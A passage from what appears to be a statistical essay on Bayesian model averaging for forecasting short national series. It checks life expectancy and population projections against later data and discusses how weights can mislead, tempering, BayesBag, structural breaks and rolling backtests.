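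The table compares some of the probabilities with the latest official figures. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare collected most of these figures from other governments up to May 2026, and warns that differences in years and methods make exact comparison difficult. The figure for Portugal comes from The Portugal News (2026).

| Projection for 2030 | Probability | Latest figure, in years |
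|---|---|---|
| South Korean women above 86.7 | 90% | 86.6 (2024) |
| South Korean women above 90 | 57% | 86.6 (2024) |
| South Korean women first among the 35 countries | 45% | 86.6 (2024), against 87.3 for Japan (2025) |
| Portuguese women in the top ten | 63% | 84.2 (2023–2025), below at least 14 of the other countries |
| South Korean men above 80 | At least 95% | 80.8 (2024) |
| Australian men above 80 | At least 95% | 81.1 (2022–2024) |
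| Swiss men above 80 | At least 95% | 82.4 (2024) |

South Korean women's life expectancy is very unlikely to reach 90 by 2030. It would have to rise by 3.4 years in six years, or 0.57 a year, but it rose by an average of 0.37 a year from 1985 to the time of the study. The Asia Business Daily's *Average Female Life Expectancy Surpasses 90 Years for the First Time* is about a table of life insurance policyholders, not the whole population, so it does not show that the projection has come true.

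Life expectancy for South Korean women rose by only 0.1 years between 2020 and 2024. It was 86.5 years in 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Born in 2020 Live 7.5 Years Longer Than Those Born in 2000*, and 85.6 in 2022, according to the same newspaper's *Life Expectancy for Those Born in 2022*. By 2024 it had recovered to 86.6. At the earlier pace, it would have risen by about 1.5 years from 2020 to 2024.

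None of the 21 models included a pandemic, so it would be unfair to judge a long-term projection by the level in 2022. Kontis and colleagues name unexpected events as the main limitation of their work. But their probabilities are for 2030, by which time most of the direct effect should have passed. *Japan Average Life Expectancy Rises in 2025* reports that life expectancy in Japan fell in 2021 and 2022 and rebounded in 2023. A temporary shock would lower life expectancy for a few years before it returned to the old trend.

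The South Korean figures have not returned to the old trend, and the pandemic is probably not the only reason. Life expectancy for both sexes together rose by 0.2 years in 2020, when few South Koreans had yet died of COVID-19. It rose by 0.2 years again in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Life expectancy of S. Korean babies born in 2024 hit record high* (2025). Single years are noisy, but both gains are well below the earlier average for women. As with the census projections from 1860, the problem may be that a long period of steady growth gave little sign of a coming slowdown.

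A life expectancy below 90 for South Korean women in 2030 would not by itself discredit the forecast, which gave that outcome a 43 percent chance. A normal distribution that matches the two published probabilities for these women has a mean of 90.5 years and a standard deviation of 3.0. If their life expectancy rises by 0.2 years annually from 2024, it will reach 87.8 in 2030, at about the 18th percentile of that distribution. That would be nearly three years below the central projection but well within a 90 percent interval.

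The general projection of rising life expectancy looks better. The study projected small gains for both Japan and the United States. Life expectancy for Japanese women rose from 86.3 years in 2010 to 87.7 in 2020, but was down to 87.3 in 2025. For American women it rose only from 81.0 in 2010 to 81.4 in 2024, and another shock of the same size could erase that gain.

The study also projected that the gap in life expectancy between women and men would narrow almost everywhere. In 2010, it was smallest in New Zealand, at 3.9 years, and largest in Poland, at 8.5. In the latest official figures, the gap is 3.4 years in New Zealand and 7.3 in Poland.

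The projected rankings have been less accurate. The study projected that women in South Korea, France, Spain and Japan would have the highest life expectancies. In the latest figures, Japan, South Korea and Spain lead, with France and Switzerland tied for fourth. For men, the study projected the highest life expectancies in South Korea, Australia and Switzerland, and some of the smallest gains in Sweden. Swedish men now have a life expectancy of 82.5 years, slightly above that of Swiss men and well above those of South Korean and Australian men. The countries' predictive distributions overlapped widely, so any particular ranking was uncertain from the start.

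As with the test scores, the 70 results, one for each sex in each country, are not independent tests because they are subject to common shocks. The fairest use of the data before 2030 is to check whether outcomes fall in the lower tail of many countries' forecasts at once, which would be evidence that the candidate models shared an overly optimistic trend.

### Eighteen models for England and Wales

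Abel and colleagues took a different approach to shocks, using a series that contained them and including models in which some periods are more volatile than others. Their data are the yearly populations of England and Wales from 1841 to 2007, a period in which the total rose from 15.8 to 53.9 million. The period included two world wars, the 1918 influenza pandemic and the postwar baby boom.

The models do not describe the population directly. If r is the yearly growth rate, they describe how much it changes from one year to the next:

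yₜ = rₜ − rₜ₋₁

In the simplest candidate, yₜ is a constant plus an independent random shock, so the growth rate is a random walk with drift. Eight autoregressive candidates add the influence of earlier changes, from one year back to eight. Each of the nine comes in two versions. One has shocks with a constant standard deviation, while the other has *stochastic volatility*, meaning that the variance of the shocks changes over time:

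ln σₜ² = α + ψ·(ln σₜ₋₁² − α) + random shock

Here α is the average level of the log variance, and ψ measures how long departures from that average last. The estimates of ψ are close to 0.9, so a rise in volatility takes six or seven years to fade by half. Estimated volatility peaked during the wars and the influenza pandemic and was lowest in 2001.

Abel and colleagues gave the 18 models equal prior probabilities and computed their marginal likelihoods by bridge sampling. They also computed weights for the nine constant-variance models alone.

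| Earlier changes included | Weight among the 9 constant-variance models | Weight of the stochastic-volatility version among all 18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.046 | 0.793 |
| 1 year | 0.019 | 0.081 |
| 2 years | 0.137 | 0.017 |
| 3 years | 0.554 | 0.098 |
| 4 years | 0.157 | 0.009 |
| 5 to 8 years | 0.086 | 0.001 |

In the comparison of all 18 models, the constant-variance versions received almost no weight. Allowing the variance to change also shifted the evidence toward the simplest model, which had a weight of 5 percent with constant variance and 79 percent with stochastic volatility. This is probably because wars caused large falls in growth followed by large recoveries. A constant-variance model can fit these reversals only by making each change depend on earlier ones, whereas a model with changing volatility can treat them as large shocks in turbulent years.

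They describe their priors as deliberately uninformative and report that these had minimal influence on the forecasts. The model weights are more sensitive to the priors. Among the models with stochastic volatility, the one with a single earlier change has an estimated coefficient of −0.015 with a posterior standard deviation of 0.087, so the data do not indicate that the coefficient is needed. With the coefficient's prior standard deviation of 1, the Bayes factor formula from the curvature example favours the simplest model by about 11 to 1, close to the ratio of 9.8 in the published weights. With a prior standard deviation of 0.3, the factor would be about 3.5. Most of the simplest model's advantage over this model therefore comes from the width of the prior.

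The effect on the forecast is smaller but not negligible. For growth in 2033, the 20th and 80th percentiles are 1.45 percentage points apart under the simplest stochastic-volatility model and 1.01 points apart under the version with four earlier changes. Moving weight towards the second model would narrow the forecast.

### The forecast for 2033

The averaged forecast has a median population of 64.0 million in 2033. It gives a 60 percent probability that the population will be between 59.0 and 69.4 million.

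| Projection for 2033 | Central figure (millions) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 models | 64.0 | 59.0 to 69.4 million, with 60 percent probability |
| Single model chosen by AIC | 61.4 | 56.8 to 66.3 million, with 60 percent probability |
| Official projection | 63.7 | Low and high variants, with no stated probability |

The single model, which includes five earlier changes and has constant variance, had a weight of 8 percent among the constant-variance models and almost none among all 18. Its central projection is 2.6 million lower than the averaged one, but most of that difference comes from the choice of error term, not from averaging. When Abel and colleagues averaged only the constant-variance models, their median growth rate for 2032 was 0.49 percent, close to the single model's 0.46 percent. With stochastic volatility, the median was 0.73 percent. Choosing the most probable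 of the 18 models would have given nearly the same forecast as averaging.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) made the official projection with a *cohort-component* method, which follows each age group forward and adds assumptions about births, deaths and migration. Its low variant was at about the 24th percentile of the averaged forecast and its high variant at the 77th. If the averaged forecast is right, the population had only a 53 percent chance of falling between them, and planners who treated the variants as the limits of what was likely would have been too confident.

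The width of the averaged forecast also depends on whether it allows volatility to return to past levels. Abel and colleagues repeated the calculation with volatility fixed at its 2006 level, which was low by historical standards. The median did not change, but the 60 percent interval shrank by about a third, to 6.8 million. The wider interval was arguably more realistic, since a new pandemic arrived a decade after the paper came out.

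### How the population forecast has held up

Abel and colleagues first tested the method on shorter series. The median forecast for 2033 was 37.6 million with data to 1977, 51.0 million with data to 1987, and 56.0 million with data to 1997. Extending the data from 1977 to 2007 raised the median forecast by 26 million.

Growth had almost stopped in the 1970s, and the models extend the latest rate, with a small drift, throughout the forecast rather than returning to an earlier rate. Observed growth stayed below the 90th percentile in each test, but all three medians were on course to be too low. Averaging did not help much with this turning point because all the models shared the same assumption about growth.

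The forecast from 2007 has been more accurate. If the median growth rate rises steadily from 0.61 percent in 2006 to 0.73 percent in 2032, the projected population is about 55.2 million at the 2011 census, which counted 56.1 million, and 58.9 million at the 2021 census, which counted 59.6 million. The same path gives about 60.2 million for mid-2024, when the ONS estimate was 61.8 million.

The uncertainty in a forecast of this type grows slowly at first and then much faster, because each shock changes the growth rate for all later years. The width of the interval grows roughly as the horizon to the power 1.5. Scaling the 2033 interval back by this rule gives a 60 percent interval of about ±2 million for 2021, and the 2021 count was comfortably inside it. The 2024 estimate was probably inside its interval too, though nearer the upper edge.

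The same scaling gives only about ±0.3 million for 2011, but the census exceeded the median by 0.9 million. About half of this gap arose because the 2011 census counted roughly half a million more people than the official estimates based on the previous census. Abel and colleagues treated the population figures as exact, so their short-term intervals could not allow for revisions to those figures. Even a simple data model with an error of 0.5 or 1 percent would have made these intervals much more realistic, with little effect on the interval for 2033.

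The population now seems likely to end up above the central forecast of 64.0 million for mid-2033. To match that forecast, it would have to grow by an average of only 0.4 percent a year from mid-2024, less than the 0.6 percent at the start of the forecast. A total of 66 or 67 million would still be inside the 60 percent interval. But the official projection for 2033 was only 0.3 million lower than the averaged median, so the outcome will be weak evidence of which method gives the better central forecast. The main advantage of the averaged forecast is that its range has a stated probability and can be tested.

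### What official bodies use

Official projections usually express uncertainty through scenarios, such as the ONS variants, or through probabilities from one model. Statistics Korea's basic scenario puts life expectancy for both sexes combined at 91.2 years in 2070, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *In 2070, South Korea Will Have the Highest Life Expectancy*. That is an average gain of about 1.5 years a decade from the 2020 level of 83.5, much slower than the past gains that informed the Lancet projections by Kontis and colleagues.

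The United Nations derives its published probabilities from a single Bayesian model for each part of the projection. *Bayesian Projection of Life Expectancy* (Sevcikova, Raftery and Chunn, 2023) provides software for the life expectancy model. In this *hierarchical* model, each country has its own parameters, but the parameters of all countries come from a common distribution. Estimates for a country with a short or noisy record can therefore use information from other countries. Unlike BMA, the model does not average over different structures.

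Comparisons between studies suggest that this omission matters. Kontis and colleagues found their projections broadly similar to those of the United Nations, but the highest United Nations figure for 2030 was below 90 years. Parr and colleagues projected that the life expectancy of Japanese women would pass 90, while Kontis and colleagues gave a substantial chance that it would not rise.

*Addressing the Life Expectancy Gap in Pension Policy* presents averaged projections for 42 national populations to 2050. It removes models that perform poorly before estimating weights for the rest, which reduces the risk that nearly equal weights will give a bad model too much influence. *Bayesian Mortality Modelling with 'Stan'* (2023) provides software that fits several mortality models and weights them by leave-future-out validation, so analysts can build their own averages.

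The main practical obstacle for a statistical office is that governments need the number of people at each age to plan schools and pensions, and the 18 models for England and Wales project only the total population. Abel and colleagues suggest modelling births, deaths and migration separately. An office with three candidate models for each would have to weight 27 combinations and decide how errors in the three parts vary together.

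## When averaging helps and when it misleads in short, noisy series

Averaging over candidate models loses little accuracy compared with using the best one when that model forecasts well, and this loss has an exact upper limit. The limit does not ensure good forecasts when every candidate is poor or when growth changes in a way that past data did not reveal.

### An upper limit on the loss

The probability that the mixture gives to the whole observed series is a sum with one term per candidate. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

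p(D) = Σⱼ p(Mⱼ) · p(D | Mⱼ) ≥ p(Mₖ) · p(D | Mₖ)

ln p(D) ≥ ln p(D | Mₖ) − ln[1 / p(Mₖ)]

As with a single model, the mixture's ln p(D) is its total log score for forecasting each observation from the earlier ones, with the model weights updated after every observation. This total is therefore lower than the best candidate's by at most the log of one over that candidate's prior probability. For three equally probable candidates, the limit is ln 3, or 1.10, which is 0.09 per forecast over twelve observations.

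An analyst who gave the census models equal weights in 1860 and updated the weights every decade would have had a total log score of 5.34 by 1910. The logistic-type model alone scored 6.15, the Gompertz 5.03 and the exponential −1.14. Averaging therefore scored about 0.8 lower than the best model and about 6.5 higher than the worst.

The limit rises with the number of candidate models, from 3.7 for 42 equally probable models to 20 for the 540 million regressions in the study of test scores by Kaplan and colleagues. Over twelve forecasts, a loss of 20 averages 1.7 per forecast, so a guarantee that loose has little value.

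The probability BMA assigns to a series is a weighted average of the candidates' marginal likelihoods, so BMA never beats the best candidate's total score on a single series. It is useful because nobody knows in advance which candidate will be best. A mixture with fixed weights, such as stacking produces, can beat every candidate because different models may do best in different years. BMA can also beat every candidate across many countries if the best model varies between them.

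The guarantee only covers how well the mixture performs relative to its own candidate models. In 1860 all three census models projected far too many people for 1910, so a mixture close to the best of them was of little use.

It also covers only forecasts that start from the prior weights. For a projection made today, the current weight wₖ replaces the prior probability, and the shortfall can reach ln(1/wₖ), which is 7.8 for a model with a weight of 0.0004. If conditions change and a nearly discarded model becomes the best one, averaging provides very little protection.

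### Evidence on combining growth curves

Averaging reduces error when the candidates make different errors. If k forecasts have the same error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation c, the variance of the error in their simple average is

σ² · [c + (1 − c)/k]

Averaging three forecasts reduces the standard deviation of the error by 42 percent if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 7 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Growth curves fitted to the same few observations often share most of their error.

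The most direct test is Meade and Islam's 1998 study, *Technological Forecasting*, which assembled 29 models of how new technologies spread and sorted them into three classes by when growth is fastest. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, calls these classes symmetric, asymmetric and flexible. The logistic model is symmetric because it grows fastest at half its ceiling.

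Using simulated series, Meade and Islam found it easier to identify the right class of models than the best model. Averaging suits this situation because several similar curves remain plausible, and the combined forecasts tended to beat those of the individual models. But simulated series contain no wars or changes in counting rules, so the result is weaker evidence about national data.

Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, tested growth curves on 120 real technologies. The test cut each series off early, at 5 percent of its eventual ceiling for instance, and compared the forecast with what followed. At that point, 68 technologies had the required minimum of five observations. The thesis compared the logistic and Gompertz curves with the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, which includes both as special cases:

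dy/dt = k · y · [1 − (y/L)^β]

Here L is the ceiling. Setting β to 1 gives the logistic, and letting β approach 0, with k rescaled, gives the Gompertz. Wagenvoort fixed β at 2/3, so growth is fastest at about 46 percent of the ceiling. From the 5 percent starting point, this curve's forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, and its typical error was smaller than the logistic's at every horizon. The Gompertz was slightly more accurate at short horizons, but its forecasts were much too low overall and its intervals far too narrow.

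Wagenvoort's thesis calls BMA a promising next step but does not test it. In its results, standard fitting methods underestimate the ceiling for more than one type of curve, sometimes even after 30 percent of the curve is visible. This suggests that averaging would not correct the error when all the estimated ceilings are too low, because their average would also be too low.

Reasonably good evidence supports combining forecasts, especially the mortality study by Kontis and colleagues. There is much less evidence that posterior model probabilities are the best weights for short growth series.

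### Counting the same evidence twice

If ten observations favour one curve over another by 10 to 1 and an analyst enters each observation twice, the odds become roughly 100 to 1. The second copy contains no new information, but the likelihood counts it as independent evidence. Autocorrelated errors have a similar effect, because part of each year's error repeats the previous year's.

Each error in Wagenvoort's model is a new shock plus 0.8 times the previous shock, so neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.49. If two curves drift apart slowly, a series with such errors is about as informative for choosing between them as a series with half as many independent observations. An analyst who ignores the correlation therefore roughly squares the odds, as with the duplicated data.

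If each year's error carries over a share ρ of the previous year's error, ignoring this correlation multiplies the log odds between two models by about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) in a long series. At ρ = 0.5 the factor is 3, so evidence that should favor one model by 4.6 to 1 appears to favor it by 100 to 1.

BIC weights have the same weakness if n is the number of years in the fit, as it is in *Synergy in fertility forecasting* (2020).

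Correlated residuals usually show up as a run of points above the fitted curve followed by a run below it. A formal estimate of the correlation is unreliable in a short series. With ten residuals, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.3 and tends to be too low, so a small estimate does not rule out a substantial correlation.

The best remedy is to include the correlation in every candidate model's error term. *Technological forecasting with nonlinear models* does this for S-shaped curves and uses a form of cross-validation to choose among them. This adds a parameter that ten observations can barely estimate. Wagenvoort avoids estimating it for each technology by fixing it at 0.8, a value based on the full set of series. Once the models allow for correlation, the weights usually move closer to the priors.

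An alternative is to *temper* the likelihood, which means raising it to a power η between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, the weights become

wₖ ∝ p(Mₖ) · p(D | Mₖ)^η

In the duplicated data, η = 0.5 restores the odds of 10 to 1. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, apply this power, which they call the learning rate, inside Bayes' theorem, so it also widens the posterior for each model's parameters. In their regressions, the size of the errors varied between observations, but the models assumed it was constant. As the data grew, ordinary BMA shifted weight to models with more and more unnecessary predictors.

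Tempering requires a value for η. Grünwald and van Ommen propose learning it from the data, which is difficult with ten observations. Tempering also weakens sound evidence, not just duplicated evidence. If the odds of 100 to 1 were correct, setting η to 0.5 would wrongly reduce them to 10 to 1. An analyst who has already modelled the autocorrelation should not also temper the likelihood to account for it, because that would correct for it twice.

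### Weights that jump between wrong models

Weights can be extreme even when the observations are independent. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) shows this with a fair coin and two wrong models. One model gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6, so they are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. An excess of twelve heads or twelve tails is enough to give one model a weight above 0.99.

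An excess that large occurs in 73 percent of datasets with 1,000 tosses and in more than 99 percent of those with a million. BMA then gives nearly all the weight to one model, and which model gets it depends only on chance.

With enough data, a slightly better model eventually receives nearly all the weight, but "the method may become overconfident before it becomes reliable". Yang and Zhu show this with coin tosses by changing one model's probability from 0.4 to 0.42, which is closer to the truth than the other model's 0.6. After 1,000 tosses, the worse model still has a weight above 0.99 in 15 percent of datasets. The risk of such an error stays above 1 percent from 36 tosses to 11,611. The error arises because the two models are wrong in opposite directions. Growth curves often have the same problem, since an exponential may project too much growth and a logistic too little.

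Ten tosses cannot push either weight above 0.99, so a short series helps keep the weights from becoming extreme when each observation is only weakly informative. An observation of a national trend can shift the weights much more, particularly if the models assume errors that are too small.

Suppose a straight line has a weight of 0.91 and forecasts 132 for next year, while a levelling curve has a weight of 0.09 and forecasts 128. The outcome is 129. If both models assume errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the Bayes factor is 55 in favour of the curve, and the line's weight falls to 0.16. If they assume a standard deviation of 2 points, the Bayes factor is only 2.7, and the line's weight falls to 0.79. Halving the assumed standard deviation multiplies the log of the Bayes factor by four.

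In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020), Oelrich and colleagues find that the weights are likely to be too extreme when the models underestimate the variability of the data, when they approximate the true process in very different ways, or when each has many parameters that the others lack. They resampled the data behind nine macroeconomic models in blocks of consecutive observations. The weights were conclusive in 35 percent of the resampled datasets, but five different models won at least once.

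A simple check is to recompute the weights with each observation left out in turn, starting with the latest. If leaving one out moves a model's weight from 0.9 to 0.2, neither figure is a reliable measure of the evidence. The census weights were similarly sensitive to a 3 percent revision of the 1870 count.

*BayesBag* turns this check into a method for setting the weights. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, describe the procedure:

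1. Draw a new dataset from the observations at random, allowing the same observation to appear more than once.
2. Compute the posterior model probabilities from the new dataset.
3. Repeat this about 100 times and average the probabilities.

Suppose 1,000 tosses of the fair coin give 515 heads. The ordinary odds in favour of the model with probability 0.6 are about 190,000 to 1. BayesBag gives that model a weight of about 0.83 with resampled datasets of 1,000 tosses and about 0.65 with datasets of 178, so smaller datasets bring the weights closer together. Huggins and Miller recommend resampled datasets of size N^0.95 by default, where N is the number of observations, or as small as N^0.75 if the models are probably badly wrong and data are plentiful.

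BayesBag is slightly too cautious when one of the candidate models is true, but it has more serious drawbacks for national series. Its theory assumes independent observations, and resampling individual years destroys the autocorrelation. Resampling blocks of years preserves some of it, but a ten-year series contains only three separate three-year blocks. Small resampled datasets can also contain too few distinct observations to fit a model. Six draws from twelve observations include on average only five different ones, which is barely enough for a curve with three parameters and an error term.

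For most short series, it is more practical to recompute the weights with one observation left out. If the weights are unstable, the analyst can move them towards the prior probabilities.

### Structural breaks

Every curve in a typical set assumes that the conditions behind past growth will continue. A war or a major change of policy can make all of them wrong in the same direction. The correlation between their errors is then close to one, so averaging cancels almost none of the error.

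Model weights measure only how well the candidates do relative to each other, so a model can receive nearly all the weight and still describe the series poorly. For the United Kingdom's gross domestic product, Bornmann and colleagues obtained a BIC of 28 for a single exponential and 238 for a logistic. If these were the only candidates, the exponential would be favored by odds of about 10⁴⁵ to 1. Yet an exponential with one change in its growth rate had a BIC of −882 and reduced the mean squared error from 1.056 to 0.058.

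Several outcomes in a row on the same side of every candidate model's forecast are a warning sign. If a model is correct, there is a 1 percent chance that two consecutive outcomes will both fall below the 10th percentile of its one-year-ahead forecasts. When this happens with every candidate at once, a break in the series is a better explanation than bad luck, unless the analyst has tracked so many series that one such coincidence was likely.

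A piecewise curve can describe a break that has already happened, but a projection also needs to allow for future ones. The analyst can add a break process to each candidate. Each year the slope changes with probability q, by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation s. A change with h years left to run alters the final level by h times its size, so over a horizon of h years the breaks add a variance of about

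q · s² · h³/3

If q is 0.03 and s is 1 point a year, breaks add forecast error with a standard deviation of about 3 points after ten years and 16 points after thirty. They may therefore account for most of the uncertainty in a long forecast, though they hardly affect a short one.

A short series contains little information about q, the yearly probability of a slope change. Ten years without a change are consistent, at the 95 percent level, with any q up to 0.26. Records from other countries are more useful. For example, 30 slope changes in 20 countries over 50 years would give an estimate of 0.03.

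Adding a break process widens the intervals but does not improve the central forecast, because the direction of the next break is unknown. Some users will find the wider intervals too vague to be helpful, but they are still better than narrow ones that assume nothing important will change for thirty years. The pandemic violated that assumption for projections of life expectancy.

### Good short-range forecasts of distant growth

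BMA gives more weight to models that predict the next observation well. A curve can do that for years and still be wrong about where growth will end. In Wagenvoort's tests, the Gompertz was the best of the three curves at short horizons and the worst at long ones. Weights based on the short-range scores would have favoured it and lowered the long-range projection.

The analyst can check which years determine the model weights by splitting the log Bayes factor into one term for each observation. If most of it comes from a few early years, or from years when the curves differed only in how they fitted a temporary dip, the weights have little to do with distant growth. Plotting the candidate curves over the full projection horizon also helps. If they nearly coincide over the observed years but end far apart, the long-range choice between them depends mostly on the priors.

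More observations from the same series help only slowly, because testing a thirty-year projection takes thirty years. Completed series from other countries allow this test now. The analyst can cut each series off at a similar stage of growth, project it thirty years ahead, and weight the growth curves by how accurately they predict the data that was cut off. This works only if the other countries followed a similar path and did not all go through the same boom.

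Without comparable series, the safest response is to limit how far short-range evidence can move the weights. If the leading model is right, giving each plausible long-run shape a weight of at least, say, 10 percent lowers the log score by at most ln(1/0.9), or 0.11, with two shapes and by at most 0.22 with three.

### Forecasts in two clusters

When some candidate models level off and others keep growing, the mixture's mean can fall in a gap between the two groups of forecasts, as it did for the invented index in year 30.

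Suppose two models have equal weights and forecast 140 and 180, each with a standard deviation of 6. The mixture has a mean of 160 and a standard deviation of 21. A reader who sees only the mixture's mean and standard deviation and assumes a normal distribution will put the chance of an outcome within 5 points of 160 at 19 percent. Under the mixture, the chance is 0.6 percent, so a school system built for 160 would very probably be too large or too small.

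A mixture of two normal forecasts with equal weights and equal standard deviations has two peaks whenever the between-model variance exceeds the within-model variance. Unequal weights or spreads change this threshold, so it is best to plot the distribution.

Even a correctly computed interval can hide the gap. The central 80 percent interval in this example runs from 135 to 185 and includes the improbable values in the middle. Two shorter intervals, from 132 to 148 and from 172 to 188, together also contain 80 percent of the probability.

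The analyst should check whether the gap between the two forecasts is real before relying on it. If the forecasts depend on whether a new law takes effect, there may be no plausible outcomes in between. But if one curve has a ceiling of 145 and the other has none, the gap may exist only because nobody included a curve with a ceiling of 200.

Separate models can often be embedded in a continuous space, according to a 2024 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog about the paper by Oelrich and colleagues. The Bertalanffy-Richards curve embeds the logistic and the Gompertz in this way. An analyst can give β a prior and average over all its values, including those between the logistic and the Gompertz, instead of weighting only those two curves. Similarly, a prior on the ceiling lets the analyst average over curves that level off at different heights.

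The continuous version avoids artificial gaps and sudden jumps from one curve to another, but it does not add information. Wagenvoort found too little evidence to estimate a different β for each technology, so with a short series the prior on β would largely determine the answer.

### A small weight on explosive growth

An exponential model can dominate the mean of a long projection even when its weight is tiny, because its forecast keeps multiplying while its weight stays fixed. Suppose it has a weight of 1 percent and the other candidates forecast no growth. If the exponential grows by 5 percent a year, it accounts for half the mean after 94 years. At 30 percent a year, roughly the recent growth of solar power, it reaches half after 18 years.

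The COVID-19 forecasts by Blanco and colleagues show how large such errors can be. The exponential model explained 96 percent of the variance in early case counts on average, but in 15 of the 28 countries, at least one of its forecasts was more than 10,000 times the later count. If a model with an error that large had a weight of 0.1 percent and every other candidate were exactly right, the mixture's mean would be at least about eleven times the actual count.

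Uncertainty about the parameters makes the problem worse. If the growth rate has a normal posterior with mean r and standard deviation s, the mean projection after h years is multiplied by

exp(r·h + s²h²/2)

The second term grows with the square of the horizon. With r = 0.03 and s = 0.02, it raises the mean by 20 percent after 30 years and by 65 percent after 50. If the analyst must also estimate the size of the errors, the usual priors give the logarithm of the future value a Student's t distribution. Its tails are so heavy that the mean of the future value is infinite. A simulation will still produce a finite average, but a few extreme draws determine it, and another run may give a very different number.

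A mean far above the median is the clearest sign that a few extreme forecasts are distorting the average. The median is much more stable and is usually the better central figure for a long projection. A model with a weight of 0.1 percent can shift it at most from the 50th to the 50.05th percentile of the other models' combined forecast. An analyst who needs a mean, for instance to estimate expected costs, should build known limits into the priors. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than live in the country, and a prior that includes this limit removes the most extreme forecasts.

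Deleting a model because of its low weight can also remove a realistic upper tail, as it would have in the census example.

The upper tail is sensitive to the method even when there is a ceiling. For solar power in 2050, Wagenvoort's thesis gives a median of about 80 petawatt-hours a year and a 90 percent interval from 13 to 470. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the same project, gives a median of about 85 and an interval from 18 to 290. The medians differ by 6 percent, but the working paper's upper limit is 38 percent lower. Solar growth is still close to exponential, so we cannot tell from the data when it will slow.

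### Borrowing information from other countries

Many of these failures occur because one short series cannot determine a ceiling, an error correlation or the frequency of breaks. Pooling addresses this by using other series to set the priors.

Benzekry and colleagues measured the benefit of an informative prior for predicting the growth of lung tumours in mice. A power law fitted to three measurements of a tumour successfully predicted the rest of its growth in 14.9 percent of cases. When they estimated how the model's parameters varied among other mice and used that distribution as a prior, the success rate rose to 62.7 percent from the same three measurements. Mice in a controlled experiment are much more alike than countries, so the gain for national series will probably be smaller.

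The same calculation for a country shows both the benefit and the drawback of pooling. Suppose five observations give a growth rate of 4 percent a year with a standard error of 2 points, while comparable countries average 2 percent with a standard deviation of 1 point. The pooled estimate is 2.4 percent, and its standard deviation is 0.9 points, less than half the original standard error. But if the country keeps growing at 4 percent, the projection for year 30 based on the pooled estimate will be almost 40 percent too low.

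The choice of comparison series matters as much as their number. Wagenvoort began with 1,362 series and kept 120, all from technologies that had reached at least 80 percent of their estimated ceilings. Wagenvoort acknowledges in the thesis that this selection favours successful technologies. A group of countries chosen because they completed a transition would have the same bias and make completion look more certain than it is.

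It is also important to pool the parameters rather than the series. Wagenvoort shows that averaging many logistic curves with different speeds and starting dates produces a curve that looks like a Gompertz. National totals are often sums of regional series, so a high weight for the Gompertz may reflect this mixing rather than how growth slows in any one region.

Even with pooled priors, Wagenvoort's predictive distributions were still somewhat overconfident about high outcomes, so Wagenvoort widened them by an amount estimated from tests on past data. Forecasts for series simulated from the model itself needed almost no widening, which means the real technologies departed from the model in ways the priors had not covered. Estimating such a correction takes dozens of completed series, so an analyst with only a few comparable countries can use them to improve the priors, but not to measure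 precisely how much wider the intervals should be.

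## Checking and reporting an averaged projection

To find out how accurate an averaged projection is likely to be, the analyst has to test the whole procedure, including the priors and weights, on outcomes it did not use.

### Running a rolling backtest

A backtest fits the models to the early part of a series and scores their forecast against the later part. A rolling backtest repeats this from several starting dates, called *forecast origins*. With a single origin, the result may reflect the peculiarities of one period, as Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, point out. The procedure has five steps:

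1. Before looking at any results, choose the origins and a horizon as close as possible to that of the projection.
2. For each origin, rebuild the dataset as it stood on that date.
3. Refit every candidate and recompute the weights from those data alone. In a short series, it is best to keep all the earlier observations at each origin.
4. Save the full predictive distribution at the chosen horizon, not just its mean.
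5. Score it against the outcome, and score simpler forecasts on exactly the same outcomes.

The second step is easy to get wrong. The revised 1870 census count appeared in 1895, so a backtest from 1880 or 1890 has to use the original count. Statistical offices also revise the outcomes, so the analyst has to choose which version to score the projections against.

*Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which release of the data counts as the outcome, settling all modelling choices before the final test period, and reporting any origins left out.

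Information about the future can also leak in through data preparation. If an analyst smooths the whole series before splitting it, the early values already contain information from later ones. Similarly, weights based on past forecasts may use, at each forecast origin, only forecasts whose outcomes were known by then.

Comparing the averaged projection with a no-change forecast, which repeats the last observation, shows whether modelling helped at all. Comparing it with the single model that has the largest weight at that origin shows whether averaging helped, and comparing it with an equal-weight average shows whether estimating the weights helped. A no-change forecast is too easy to beat when a series rises steadily, so it makes sense to add a forecast that continues the recent trend.

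The census example allows two separate forty-year tests. All figures are in millions.

| Forecast | 1900, from 1860 | 1950, from 1910 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMA, with BIC weights | 104 | 151 | 14 |
| Model with the largest weight | 103 | 147 | 16 |
| Last decade's growth rate continues | 106 | 198 | 38 |
| Equal weights | 105 | 203 | 40 |
| No change | 31 | 92 | 52 |
| Census count | 76 | 151 | |

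BMA clearly beats the no-change forecast, but its error is only 2 million smaller than the single model's. That difference comes entirely from 1950, when BMA's accuracy was partly due to luck. Equal weighting does badly because it still gives the exponential model a third of the weight in 1910. Two forecasts are far too few to rank the top two methods.

The test also makes all three models look better than they should, because the candidates for this example were chosen with knowledge of later American growth. Larger studies have the same problem. In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they designed one of their models after seeing another model's historical forecasts. Only a forecast published before the outcome avoids this problem completely.

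### Measuring accuracy

The log score depends only on the probability density at the outcome. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) also gives credit for probability placed nearby. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a form that is easy to compute:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½·E|X − X′|

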